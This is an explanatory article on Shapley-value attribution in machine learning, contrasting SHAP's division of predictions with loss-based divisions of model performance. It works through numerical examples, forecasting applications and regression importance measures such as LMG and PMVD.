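# Shapley attribution of a model's performance rather than its output

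## Shapley values, model outputs and measures of performance

Shapley values divide a total among the players who produced it together, using a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. In machine learning, the players are usually features, the input variables of a predictive model, and the total is usually one of the model's predictions. Dividing a prediction in this way gives an output attribution. The total can also be a measure of how good the predictions were, such as an average error, in which case the result is a performance attribution. This requires the true outcome, which an output attribution never uses.

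### Credit depends on the order

Suppose a model prices rectangular plots of land at 100 dollars per square metre. The plots are 10 or 30 metres long and 10 or 20 metres wide, and all four combinations are equally common. The model's prices are therefore 10, 20, 30 and 60 thousand dollars, with an average of 30 thousand.

The model's price for the largest plot is 60 thousand. A buyer who knows neither measurement might guess the average, 30 thousand. A buyer who knows only the length (30 metres) knows the price is 30 or 60 thousand and guesses 45. A buyer who knows only the width (20 metres) knows it is 20 or 60 and guesses 40. So length alone raises the guess by 15 thousand, width alone by 10, and the two together by 30. The extra 5 thousand arises because the model multiplies length by width, so added width raises the price of a long plot more than that of a short one.

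The 5 thousand goes to whichever dimension the buyer learns second. If the buyer learns the length first, length and width each get 15 thousand. If the buyer learns the width first, width gets 10 thousand and length gets 20 thousand. There is no reason to prefer either order, so Shapley's method averages them, which gives 17.5 thousand to length and 12.5 thousand to width.

### The formula and the axioms

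For the general case, call any subset of the players a coalition, and call the rule that gives each coalition S a number the value function, v(S). In the land example v is 30 for the empty coalition, 45 for length, 40 for width and 60 for both. Line the players up in some order, let them join one at a time, and record how much v changes when player i joins. The Shapley value of player i is the average of that change over all possible orders:

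$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^{\pi})\right]$$

n is the number of players, π runs over the n! orders, and P is the set of players before i in π. With two players there are two orders, so length gets ½[(45 − 30) + (60 − 40)] = 17.5 and width gets ½[(60 − 45) + (40 − 30)] = 12.5.

Many orders repeat the same comparison, because it makes no difference to player i how the players ahead of it lined up among themselves. Most papers therefore group the orders by coalition:

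$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}w(S)\left[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\right],\qquad w(S)=\frac{1}{n\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

The sum runs over the coalitions that do not include i, and the binomial coefficient counts how many of them are the same size as S. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics behind such methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) interpret the weight w(S) as the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random order of the players. With three players, the weight is 1/3 if i joins first, 1/3 if i joins last, and 1/6 for each of the two ways i can join second.

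Averaging over orders might seem like one reasonable compromise among several. The usual argument for it is that no other rule satisfies these four axioms together:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to v(all players) minus v(no players). In the example, 17.5 + 12.5 = 60 − 30.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same share.
- Dummy: a player who never changes the value of any coalition gets nothing.
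- Linearity: if one value function is the sum of two others, each player's share in it is the sum of that player's shares in the two, and doubling a value function doubles the shares.

The proof uses the fact that any value function assigning 0 to the empty group is a weighted sum of simple games, in each of which one fixed group produces 1 if all its members are present and 0 otherwise. In such a game, outsiders get nothing by the dummy axiom, and the members split the 1 equally by symmetry and efficiency. By linearity, each player's total is the weighted sum of its shares in these games. The land example breaks down into a length game worth 15, a width game worth 10 and a joint game worth 5, so each feature gets its own amount plus half of the 5.

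The starting value does not affect the shares, because adding a constant to the value of every coalition leaves them unchanged. *Shapley Values* (2025) shows this by splitting off the constant as a separate game in which every player is a dummy. The axioms also allow negative shares. A player who lowers the total gets one, which will happen often when the total is a measure of performance.

Linearity is very useful for attributing performance because it makes the shares of an average error equal to the averages of the shares computed case by case.

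Calculating exact Shapley values requires the value of v for all 2ⁿ coalitions, or about a million values for 20 features. For larger models, analysts evaluate a sample of coalitions and estimate the shares. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, tested estimators that used roughly 100 coalitions per feature. For a dataset with 101 features, they used 11,126 of more than 10³⁰ possible coalitions.

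### Running a model without one of its inputs

The axioms determine how to divide the total once v is defined, but not how to choose v, which is less obvious than it looks for a trained model. The land model multiplies length by width, so it cannot produce an output from length alone. Most models likewise need a complete input and have no operation for leaving a feature out. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) state this problem in the section heading "Machine learning models are not coalitional games" in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*.

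The buyer's guess of 45 thousand got round this by averaging over the possible widths. That was a convention, and there are others. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, collected the removal rules in use, including some that only make sense for images, such as blurring. The main ones are these:

- Default values put a fixed number in place of the withheld feature, such as zero or its average.
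- Marginal removal averages the predictions over values of the withheld features drawn from the data, regardless of the features that the analyst keeps.
- Independent sampling draws each withheld feature separately, either from its own distribution in the data or evenly from its whole range.
- Conditional removal averages over values that are plausible given the kept features.
- The tree rule, for models made of decision trees, follows both branches wherever a tree asks about a withheld feature, and weights each branch by how much of the data went down it.
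- A surrogate is an extra model that learns to reproduce the original's predictions from partial inputs.
- Training with gaps blanks out inputs while the model is learning, so that it can cope with missing ones later.
- Refitting trains a separate model for every coalition, on the features in that coalition alone.

The choice of removal method can change the shares even when the model and the plot stay the same. Suppose the analyst withholds a measurement of the large plot by setting it to zero. The model's price is then zero for every coalition except the full one, so the 60 thousand splits evenly, with 30 thousand for each feature. Averaging had given 17.5 and 12.5 thousand, out of a total of 30 thousand. Marginal and conditional removal agree for these plots because length and width vary independently, but they generally give different shares when features are correlated.

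### SHAP and the division of predictions

The best-known choice of v comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), who called their method SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. The players are the features, and v(S) is the expected prediction given only the values of the features in S. The shares add up to the difference between the prediction for the case at hand and a base value, which is the average prediction. The land calculation above was a SHAP calculation, with a base value of 30 thousand and a prediction of 60 thousand. For a linear model with independent features, each feature's share is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean.

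SHAP is defined with conditional removal. The conditional averages are hard to estimate, so Lundberg and Lee also proposed treating the features as independent, which amounts to marginal removal. According to Covert and colleagues, marginal removal is the default in the software.

SHAP was not the first use of Shapley values on predictions. Sarpong and Commey trace the idea to earlier work by Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who had already divided the change from an expected output to a prediction and used sampling to avoid going through every subset. What Lundberg and Lee added was a unification. They showed that six existing explanation methods all had the same additive form, and that only the Shapley values satisfy three properties they considered desirable within it. (The theorem takes v as given, so it cannot say whether v was a good choice.)

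Several things probably helped SHAP become what most people mean by "Shapley values" in machine learning. It came with a free software package, shap, which Chen and colleagues call the most famous one for the purpose. It works on any model, and a fast exact algorithm for tree models followed. It also does not need true outcomes. *Shift-Invariant Attribute Scoring for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks via Shapley Value* (2025) notes that a value function built from a loss uses more information, since it includes the labels, but cannot be computed on unlabelled data. A bank that has just scored a loan application can explain the score today, but it may not know the score's error for years.

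### Loss, risk, R-squared and AUC

To attribute performance one first needs a number for it, and four such numbers come up again and again.

A loss measures how wrong one prediction is, given the true outcome. If the model prices a plot at 60,000 and it sells for 40,000, the absolute error is 20,000 and the squared error is 400 million. Classifiers that output probabilities often use the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true class. If that probability was 90%, the loss is about 0.11, and if it was 10%, the loss is about 2.30.

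The risk is the average loss over all the data the source could produce. The average loss on a test sample estimates it. For example, squared errors of 400 and 0 on two test plots give an estimated risk of 200.

R-squared compares the model's squared error with that of a dull competitor that always predicts the average outcome:

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\text{sum of the model's squared errors}}{\text{sum of squared errors when predicting the mean}}$$

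Suppose the true outcomes are 1, 2 and 3. Predicting the mean, 2, every time gives squared errors that sum to 2. Predictions of 1, 2 and 2 give a sum of 1, so R-squared is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. Predictions of 3, 2 and 1 give a sum of 8, so R-squared is 1 − 8/2 = −3. A negative R-squared means that the model did worse than predicting the mean, and there is no lower limit, according to the documentation of *r2_score* in the Python library scikit-learn. This can surprise people who know R-squared from linear regression. A least-squares fit with an intercept cannot score below zero on the data it was fitted to, because predicting the mean is always one of the possible fits, but it can score below zero on new data.

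AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, applies to classifiers that give each case a score. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. If two borrowers who defaulted scored 0.9 and 0.4, and two who repaid scored 0.6 and 0.1, the defaulter has the higher score in three of the four pairs that match a defaulter with a borrower who repaid, so the AUC is 0.75. Random scores give about 0.5. Since AUC compares cases with each other, it can't be computed for a single prediction, as a loss can.

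### Three choices that fix an explanation

Covert and colleagues examined 26 explanation methods that work by removing features and found that three choices specify each one: how it removes features, which model behaviour it then measures, and how it summarises the results. Any removal rule can be combined with any behaviour and any summary.

Shapley values are one way to summarize the features' contributions. In the land example, they add up to the 30 thousand to be explained, while two simpler summaries do not. Removing length from the full model lowers the value by 20 thousand, and removing width lowers it by 15 thousand, for a total of 35 thousand. Starting with no features, adding length alone raises the value by 15 thousand, and adding width alone raises it by 10 thousand, for a total of 25 thousand.

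The choice of behaviour is the one that separates output from performance. Four of the methods in the framework share both the removal rule (conditional, at least by definition) and the Shapley summary, and differ only in what they measure:

| Method | What v(S) measures | Uses the true outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | The prediction for one case, made from the features in S | No |
| LossSHAP | Minus the loss of that prediction | Yes |
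| SAGE | Minus the risk over the whole dataset | Yes |
| Shapley Effects | Minus the average loss between the prediction from S and the model's own full prediction | No |

The minus signs ensure that a higher v means a better result. Shapley Effects covers a whole dataset and contains a loss, but it is still an output attribution because it compares the model with itself. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction between two kinds of dataset-wide explanation. Its sensitivity game measures how much the predictions vary, and its risk game measures how good they are.

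Changing only the behaviour turns SHAP into a performance attribution. Suppose the large plot, which the model predicted would sell for 60 thousand, sells for 40. The model and the averaging over missing measurements stay the same, but v is now minus the absolute error. With no features the guess is 30 and the error is 10. With length alone the guess is 45 and the error is 5. With width alone the guess is 40 and the error is 0, and with both features the error is 20. If length joins first, it reduces the error by 5 and width then increases it by 15. If width joins first, it reduces the error by 10 and length then increases it by 20. Averaging over the two orders gives shares of −7.5 for length and −2.5 for width, which sum to −10 because the full model's error is 10 thousand larger than that of the average guess. In the output attribution for the same plot, the shares were +17.5 and +12.5.

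## Why attributing a model's output cannot explain its errors

An output attribution takes no account of the true outcome, y. SHAP's value function, for example, contains only the model, f, and the features, X:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\left[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\right]$$

Here x_S denotes the values of the features in S for the case at hand. If the relation between features and outcomes changes but the distribution of the features doesn't, v(S) stays the same for every coalition. The Shapley values therefore stay the same too, even though the model's errors can grow without limit.

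Other removal rules do not help. Default values and marginal removal also need only f and X. Refitting a model for every coalition uses outcomes, but only those in the training data, so a change in outcomes after training does not alter those output attributions either.

### A feature that reverses its effect

Suppose a model f = x₁ + x₂ adds two independent, normally distributed features, each with mean 0 and variance 1. In the validation data, the outcomes follow y = x₁ + x₂ + noise, where the noise also has variance 1. The model matches the true relation exactly, so its only errors are the noise and its average squared error is 1. The outcomes have variance 3, so R-squared is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, the highest any model could achieve on these data.

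In deployment the effect of the second feature reverses, so y = x₁ − x₂ + noise. The model and the distribution of the features stay the same. The model's error (outcome minus prediction) is now −2x₂ + noise, which has an average square of 4 + 1 = 5. The outcomes still have variance 3, so R-squared is 1 − 5/3 = −2/3, meaning the model does worse than always predicting the average outcome.

Since both coefficients are 1 and both means are 0, each feature's SHAP value is the feature's own value. For a case with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, the model predicts 2 and each feature gets +1. The outcomes of such cases average 2 at validation and 0 in deployment, but the SHAP values are the same in both. To summarise a whole dataset, analysts usually take the mean absolute SHAP value of each feature. For a standard normal variable this is √(2/π), or about 0.80, so both features get 0.80 at validation and in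 deployment.

A fixed-model attribution of performance keeps the same model and the same removal rule, but compares each coalition's prediction with the outcomes. These are the average squared errors:

| Features present | Prediction | Loss at validation | Loss in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| x₁ | x₁ | 2 | 2 |
| x₂ | x₂ | 2 | 6 |
| Both | x₁ + x₂ | 1 | 5 |

The 6 is the variance of the error from predicting x₂ when the outcome is x₁ − x₂ + noise. That error is x₁ − 2x₂ + noise, so its variance is 1 + 4 + 1.

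At validation, each feature lowers the loss by 1 whichever order they join in. Dividing by the outcome variance of 3, each contributes 1/3 to R-squared. In deployment, x₁ still lowers the loss by 1, from 3 to 2 if it joins first and from 6 to 5 if it joins second. But x₂ now raises it by 3, from 3 to 6 if it joins first and from 2 to 5 if it joins second. The contributions to R-squared are therefore 1/3 for x₁ and −1 for x₂, which add up to the −2/3 that the analyst wanted to explain. The contribution of x₁ is the same as at validation, so the drop in R-squared is entirely due to the change in x₂'s contribution.

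SHAP values can also change when nothing has gone wrong. Suppose the original relation still holds and the variance of x₂ doubles. Its mean absolute SHAP value rises from 0.80 to about 1.13, which someone monitoring the model might take as a warning. But the average squared error stays at 1, and R-squared improves to 3/4 because there is now more variation for the model to predict correctly.

### Shapley effects and the three games

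SHAP explains single predictions, so one might hope that an output attribution for the whole dataset would do better. The best-established one comes from sensitivity analysis, the study of how uncertain inputs affect the results of a computer simulation. Its value function is the variance in the output that a group of inputs accounts for:

$$v(S)=\operatorname{Var}\left(\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S]\right)$$

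Owen proposed dividing this variance with Shapley values in 2014, and the shares are now called Shapley effects. Researchers often divide them by the output's total variance so that they add up to 1. Under squared error, this variance differs from the loss-based v(S) in the previous section's table only by a constant, so the shares are the same.

Plischke, Rabitti and Borgonovo (2020), in *Computing Shapley Effects for Sensitivity Analysis*, used a standard test function that shows what these shares can reveal:

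$$Y=\sin(X_1)\left(1+\tfrac{1}{10}X_3^4\right)+7\sin(X_2)^2$$

The inputs are independent and uniform between −π and π. The Shapley effects are about 0.44 for X₁, 0.44 for X₂ and 0.12 for X₃. X₃ explains no variance on its own because it only multiplies sin(X₁), which averages zero, so a method that examined one input at a time would miss its effect. Its 0.12 is half of the 0.24 that comes from its interaction with X₁.

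Shapley effects also cope with dependent inputs and, as Plischke and colleagues note, are never negative. Knowing one more input cannot reduce the variance that the known inputs explain. This is convenient when an engineer wants to understand a simulator's output, but it is a serious limitation for studying errors, because a Shapley effect cannot show that a feature does harm. In the running example, the four coalitions have values 0, 1, 1 and 2 both before and after the reversal, so each feature keeps half of the variance.

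The sensitivity and risk games of Fumagalli and colleagues make the comparison easy. Together with a local game for single cases, they all start from the model's prediction when only the features in S are present. Here are the Shapley values of all three for the running example, with x₁ = x₂ = 1 as the single case:

| Game | What v(S) measures | Shares at validation (x₁, x₂) | Shares in deployment (x₁, x₂) |
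|---|---|---|---|
| Local | One prediction | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Sensitivity | Variance of predictions | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Risk | Minus the average loss | 1, 1 | 1, −3 |

The Shapley formula is the same in every row, so only the outcomes can account for the −3. Finding the problem here does not require Shapley values. Permutation importance, which Fumagalli and colleagues also place under the risk game, shuffles one feature's column and records how the loss changes. Shuffling x₂ raises the average squared error from 1 to 3 at validation but lowers it from 5 to 3 in deployment. Permutation importance is cruder than Shapley attribution of the output, but it is better at detecting a failure like this one because it uses outcomes.

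The risk game can reuse the partial predictions an analyst has computed across a dataset for the sensitivity game, so it requires few additional runs of the model. It also requires the outcomes, which may be expensive or slow to obtain.

### When output and performance shares agree

At validation the sensitivity game and the risk game gave the same shares. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, prove a general result behind this. (This is the paper that introduced SAGE.) Suppose the loss is squared error, the removal rule is conditional, and the model equals the conditional expectation of the outcome, f(X) = E[Y | X], which is the best prediction that the features allow. Averaging f over the withheld features then gives E[Y | X_S], the best prediction from the features in S. The reduction in loss from knowing those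 features is

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)-\mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid X_S)\right]=\operatorname{Var}\left(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_S]\right)$$

by the law of total variance. The right-hand side is also the variance of the partial prediction, which is the value function for Shapley effects. The two games agree for every coalition, so their shares must agree as well.

The shares can also coincide in other cases, although Covert and colleagues call this the only one. One example is the model f = x₁ on the validation data, where y = x₁ + x₂ + noise. This model is not the conditional expectation, because it leaves out x₂, which is as useful as x₁. Its partial predictions are 0 with no features, x₁ with the first, 0 with the second and x₁ with both. Their variances are 0, 1, 0 and 1. The losses are 3, 2, 3 and 2, so the reductions from the starting loss are also 0, 1, 0 and 1. Both games therefore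 give x₁ a share of 1 and x₂ a share of 0.

A little algebra gives the condition that matters. With squared error and conditional removal, the reduction in loss for a coalition is

$$2\operatorname{Cov}(f_S,Y)-\operatorname{Var}(f_S)$$

where f_S is the partial prediction. This equals Var(f_S) exactly when Cov(f_S, Y) = Var(f_S), or in other words when the error Y − f_S is uncorrelated with the prediction f_S. The conditional expectation meets this condition for every coalition. If the features are independent, so does the best model built on any subset of them, which is why f = x₁ passes. In deployment the original model fails it badly. For x₂ alone the covariance with the outcome is −1 and the variance is 1, so the "reduction" is −2 − 1 = −3.

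So an analyst can read Shapley effects as shares of accuracy after establishing that, for every coalition, the model's errors are unrelated to its predictions. But checking this requires the outcomes, and anyone who has them could divide the loss directly. The two sets of shares can also agree when the model is poor. The lazy model has an R-squared of 1/3 when 2/3 was achievable, and neither game shows that including x₂ would have helped, because both keep the model as it is.

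### Dividing the error of inflation forecasts

Explaining errors matters to economic forecasters because they fit models to the past, use them on a future that may behave differently, and learn the outcome soon afterwards. *The Anatomy of Out-of-Sample Forecasting Accuracy* (Borup, Goulet Coulombe and colleagues, 2022) introduced the performance-based Shapley value for this setting. It divides the loss of a series of forecasts among the predictors, for any model and any loss function. The players are the predictors in the fitted models, and the baseline is the loss from the models' average forecasts.

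The authors' software has an artificial example on its page in PyPI, the online index of Python packages. The data cover 500 days, and the outcome is the sum of three independent features plus noise, much like the running example before the reversal. The software fits a model to the first 100 days, forecasts the next day, adds that day to the training data and repeats. For linear regression, the root mean squared error is 2.106 with no predictors. The three predictors' shares are −0.414, −0.386 and −0.371, which are negative because each predictor reduces the error. Together they bring it down to the model's actual error of 0.935.

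The same page also divides the error over just the first ten days of forecasts. In that window the third predictor raises the regression's root mean squared error by 0.317. The rule generating the data never changes, and the increase is due to chance in a small sample. A positive share of the error over a short period is therefore weak evidence of a lasting problem, though a forecaster who saw this number in real data might well conclude that the predictor had stopped working.

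According to the PyPI page, dividing the forecasts themselves among the predictors gives contributions that "bear no relation to forecasting accuracy". This is slightly overstated, because a model equal to the conditional expectation is an exception. It is still sound advice for forecasters, who cannot know in advance that they have such a model.

Borup and colleagues also test whether the predictors that matter most to a model are the ones that make it accurate. They rank the predictors by an output attribution over the training data and again by performance-based Shapley value, then compare the two rankings using what they call the model accordance score. The score is a useful summary, but ranks alone can hide the fact that a predictor makes the model less accurate. If the running example's model is changed slightly to f = x₁ + 0.9x₂, x₁ ranks first and x₂ second in deployment, both by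 mean absolute SHAP value and by contribution to accuracy. Yet x₁ lowers the loss by 1 and x₂ raises it by 2.61, so it helps to check the signs and sizes of the shares as well.

*The Anatomy of Out-of-Sample Forecasting Accuracy* forecasts US inflation with a large set of predictors and several machine-learning models. The 2022 version reports important discrepancies between the predictors' in-sample importance and their contributions to out-of-sample accuracy. It uses simulations to study overfitting, structural breaks and changes in the predictors' volatility as possible sources. The reversal of x₂ is a simple example of a structural break. Overfitting would produce a similar gap even if the economy didn't change, because a model can rely heavily on a pattern that was only noise in the training data.

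However, such a comparison switches both from training data to new data and from outputs to losses. The 2022 version also includes an output attribution for the out-of-sample forecasts. Comparing that attribution with the performance-based shares separates the two changes, because both are calculated on the same data and only the performance-based shares use outcomes.

*Forecasting in the Fog* (2026) compares in-sample and out-of-sample SHAP values for a random forest that forecasts inflation. With the data available in real time, before later revisions, the importance of the unemployment rate rises from 0.025 in-sample to 0.107 out-of-sample. The paper concludes that in-sample SHAP values are not reliable estimates of a feature's forecasting relevance. That is reasonable, but the out-of-sample values do not measure relevance either. The higher value means that unemployment moved the out-of-sample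 forecasts more than the in-sample ones, whether or not it made them more accurate.

*Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (2026) divides the improvement in accuracy over a benchmark, which combines two other forecasts, among five groups of predictors built from detailed price data. One group captures the time of year, and all five correspond to meaningful quantities in economic theory. With only five groups, the paper can evaluate all 32 coalitions at each forecast horizon instead of sampling them. A positive share means that a group lowers the forecast error, the opposite of the sign convention in the software above.

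### Comparing SHAP plots for right and wrong predictions

Many analysts use SHAP to study errors by separating the cases the model got right from those it got wrong, drawing a SHAP plot for each group, and looking for differences. This procedure uses the outcomes to sort the cases, so the objection to plain SHAP values does not fully apply.

Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, give a typical example. They trained a classifier based on the language model RoBERTa to detect toxic comments on news sites. Of 4,000 test comments, it correctly flagged 196, wrongly flagged 118 and missed 120 toxic ones. They then compared word attributions in a few representative cases of each kind. In some of the false alarms, SHAP put most of the weight on a single swear word or political term. In the misses, the attributions were weak and spread out. They concluded that the classifier relies too much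 on isolated trigger words and misses subtler toxicity.

This may well be correct, and the exercise seems worthwhile as a source of hypotheses, but it provides little evidence for them. The attributions in the misses are weak partly because a missed comment has, by definition, a low toxicity score. SHAP values have to add up to the difference between that score and the average, so their sum cannot be large. As for the trigger words, Dhara and Sheth found that a few explicit insults also dominated comments that the classifier flagged correctly. To know whether reliance on a word does harm, one has to count both the false alarms and the correct flags it leads to, which a handful of chosen examples doesn't allow. If a word led to 20 false alarms and 60 correct flags, for instance, a classifier that ignored it might well make more mistakes.

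Sorted plots do work in the running example. In deployment the error is −2x₂ + noise, so the largest errors come from cases where x₂ is far from zero. The SHAP values of x₂ will be larger among the bad predictions than among the good ones, while those of x₁ will look the same in both groups. At validation, neither feature's SHAP values would differ between the groups. An analyst who drew these plots would correctly suspect x₂.

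But the same plots can also single out a feature that the model uses correctly. Suppose the model is still f = x₁ + x₂, but y = x₁ + x₂ + x₁u, where u is independent noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The outcome is now harder to predict when x₁ is far from zero, as incomes might be harder to predict for people with unusual careers. The coalition losses are still 3, 2, 2 and 1, as in the original validation data, so each feature again contributes 1/3 of R-squared. But the large errors all come from cases with large values of x₁ or u, so x₁ would stand out in the sorted plots, even though removing it would double the loss.

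The sorted plots show where the errors occur, but not which feature makes them worse. A better chart for regression models plots each feature's SHAP value against the signed error. When x₂ reverses, predictions are too high on average for cases with a positive SHAP value for x₂ and too low for cases with a negative one. When x₁ only makes the outcome noisier, the errors get larger at both ends but still average zero. This chart distinguishes the two situations with almost no extra work, but it still does not produce shares that add up to the loss.

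### Explaining a decision before the outcome is known

Some questions need an output attribution rather than a performance attribution. If a platform removes someone's comment and they ask why, "mostly because of this word" is a proper answer, whether or not the classifier's decision was right. A moderator reviewing the flag has no true label yet, since producing one is the moderator's job. And if a bank turns down a loan applicant, nobody will ever learn whether that person would have repaid, so there is no loss to divide among the features.

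Auditors may also want to know whether a model uses a feature, whether or not it helps. A feature can affect every decision and still have a zero share of performance. For example, under the definition in *Measuring the Driving Forces of Predictive Performance* (2022), a feature in a linear model gets no share of R-squared if it is uncorrelated with the outcome in the test sample, however large its coefficient. If that feature were an applicant's age, a regulator would probably still want to know that the model uses it.

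In the running example, the SHAP values of 0.80 and 0.80 correctly show that both features move the deployed model's predictions equally. Once enough outcomes have come in to show that x₂ makes the predictions worse, SHAP values can also identify the pending cases that x₂ has affected most, so that someone can review those first.

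## Dividing R-squared among features by refitting the model

An attribution that leaves the model f = x₁ unchanged cannot show whether adding x₂ would improve it, because that requires fitting a model that includes x₂. A refit attribution fits a model for each coalition S of features. Its v(S) is the R-squared of the best model that uses only the features in S, and the Shapley formula divides the full model's R-squared among the features.

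### Averaging over orders before SHAP

Statisticians were dividing R-squared among features long before SHAP. When features enter a linear regression one at a time, each increases the explained variance, and if the features are correlated, the increases depend on the order of entry. In a 1980 textbook, Lindeman, Merenda and Gold proposed averaging the increases over all possible orders, a method now called LMG after their initials. William Kruskal made it better known in 1987, although he mainly suggested a variant whose shares do not add up to the total.

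LMG did not come from game theory. Grömping's *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition* (2007) describes its original justification as "quite ad hoc" and suggests that this, together with the heavy computation, kept LMG out of the statistical mainstream. Stufken pointed out in 1992 that a generalised version, hierarchical partitioning, was equivalent to the Shapley value. Lipovetsky and Conklin reinvented LMG using game theory in 2001 and called the shares Shapley net effects. Bell, Devanathan and Boyd's *Efficient Shapley Performance Attribution for Least-Squares Regression* (2024) lists several more rediscoveries, many of which don't mention Shapley.

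A way to compute Shapley shares of a regression's performance existed 37 years before SHAP popularized Shapley shares of predictions. Grömping also wrote relaimpo, an R package that computes LMG and its main competitors.

### Two correlated features

Suppose two features have correlations of 0.6 and 0.5 with the outcome, and 0.5 with each other. On its own, each feature gives an R-squared equal to its squared correlation with the outcome, so v is 0.36 for x₁ and 0.25 for x₂. For both together,

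$$R^2=\frac{r_1^2+r_2^2-2r_1r_2\rho}{1-\rho^2}=\frac{0.36+0.25-0.30}{0.75}\approx 0.413$$

where r₁ and r₂ are the correlations with the outcome and ρ is the correlation between the features. The total is well below 0.36 + 0.25 because the features partly carry the same information.

If x₁ enters first, it adds 0.360 to R², and if it enters second, it adds 0.413 − 0.250 = 0.163. The average is 0.262. For x₂, the two amounts are 0.250 and 0.053, which average 0.152. These averages are the LMG shares, and they add up to 0.413 apart from rounding.

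There are several other ways to score the same two features:

| Rule | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-squared of the feature alone | 0.360 | 0.250 | 0.610 |
| Gain from adding the feature last | 0.163 | 0.053 | 0.217 |
| Standardised coefficient times correlation | 0.280 | 0.133 | 0.413 |
| LMG | 0.262 | 0.152 | 0.413 |

Grömping notes that all four rules would agree if the features were uncorrelated. Here, only the last two give shares that sum to the total R-squared. The product rule, which Hoffman proposed in 1960, is much easier to compute than LMG, but it can give a negative share to a feature that improves the fit. If the correlation between x₂ and the outcome were 0.2 instead of 0.5, adding x₂ would still raise R-squared from 0.360 to 0.373, but its share under the product rule would be −0.027. LMG shares cannot be negative, because adding a feature never worsens a least-squares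 fit on the data used to fit it.

### Credit for a proxy

LMG can give a share of R-squared to a feature whose regression coefficient is zero, which many people find hard to accept. Suppose the outcome depends on one feature, the cause, plus noise. A second feature, the proxy, has a correlation of 0.9 with the cause and is related to the outcome only through the cause. Once the cause is in the regression, the proxy's coefficient is zero and it adds nothing to R-squared.

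The cause alone gives the same R-squared as both features together, and the proxy alone gives 0.9² = 81% of it. The proxy gets 81% of the credit when it enters first and nothing when it enters second, so its average share is 40.5%. The cause gets the other 59.5%. In general, a proxy like this whose correlation with the cause is ρ gets ρ²/2 of the credit, which approaches one half as ρ approaches 1.

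Adding more proxies reduces the cause's share of R-squared further. If the analyst adds an exact copy of the proxy to the data, the cause's share falls from 59.5% to 46%, even though the cause and the outcome have not changed.

Barry Feldman considered this a fault. He required a feature with a zero coefficient to get a zero share, a condition called exclusion, and in 2005 he proposed the proportional marginal variance decomposition (PMVD) to satisfy it. PMVD also averages over orders, but with unequal weights that depend on the data. With two features, the weight of an order is inversely proportional to the explained variance that the second feature adds.

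In the example with correlations of 0.6 and 0.5, x₁ alone falls 0.053 short of the full model's R-squared, and x₂ alone falls 0.163 short. The order that starts with x₁ therefore gets about three quarters of the weight, and the shares are 0.312 and 0.102 instead of the 0.262 and 0.152 that equal weights give. In the proxy example, the cause alone reaches the full R-squared, so the order that starts with it gets all the weight and the proxy's share is zero.

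Grömping agrees that exclusion is reasonable for prediction when all the useful features are available, but defends LMG for questions about causes, because different causal structures can produce the same regression. Suppose that crop yield depends on soil moisture, and that rainfall has a correlation of 0.9 with soil moisture. In a regression that includes moisture, rainfall has a coefficient of zero, but it would be odd to tell a farmer that rain doesn't matter, since rain wets the soil. Now replace rainfall with the reading of a moisture sensor that also has a correlation of 0.9 with the true moisture. The correlations and coefficients are the same, but changing the reading would do nothing for the crop.

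PMVD gives zero in both cases, which is right for the sensor but wrong for the rain. Rain arguably deserves 81% of the credit, since that share of moisture's explanatory power comes from rain. LMG's 40.5%, halfway between 81% and zero, is not correct in either case, but it is a sensible hedge for someone who doesn't know which case they are in.

In simulations with four features, Grömping found that PMVD shares varied distinctly more from sample to sample than LMG shares when the features had positive correlations, though less when some true coefficients were zero. Resampling the data gave confidence intervals for LMG that were somewhat too narrow, with error rates up to about twice the intended level in some settings. Legal problems may also have limited the use of PMVD. According to the relaimpo page at BHT Berlin, the version for US users leaves PMVD out, although the relevant patents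 had lapsed by May 2016. The R function *pmvd* now computes PMVD shares for both linear and logistic regression.

For prediction, the two numbers averaged to get 40.5% seem more useful than either decomposition, because the average hides when the proxy is worth collecting. The proxy achieves 81% of the possible R-squared on its own and adds nothing once the model includes the cause. A hospital that can measure the cause should therefore ignore the proxy, and one that can't afford to measure the cause should collect the proxy.

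### From linear regression to any model

LMG assumes a linear model, but the definition does not need one. Williamson and Feng (2020), in *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values*, define the value of a coalition as

$$v(S)=\max_{f\in\mathcal{F}_S}V(f,P)$$

Here V is a measure of predictive performance, such as R-squared, AUC, classification accuracy or a measure based on the log loss. P is the population the data come from, and 𝓕_S is a rich class of functions that ignore every feature outside S. For R-squared, the best f is the conditional expectation of the outcome given the features in S. The resulting shares are called the Shapley population variable importance measure, or SPVIM.

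These shares describe the population rather than any particular model, so two analysts using different algorithms are trying to estimate the same numbers. The true shares are never negative, because the best model can always ignore an extra feature, but estimates from finite data can be negative.

To estimate the shares, Williamson and Feng sample coalitions, fit a model to each, and score it on held-out data. They then estimate the Shapley values as the coefficients of a weighted linear regression in which the observations are coalitions, the response is v(S), and the inputs record which features are present. The weights are highest for coalitions with very few features or nearly all of them. Sampling by these weights draws the same coalitions repeatedly, which reduces the number of models to fit.

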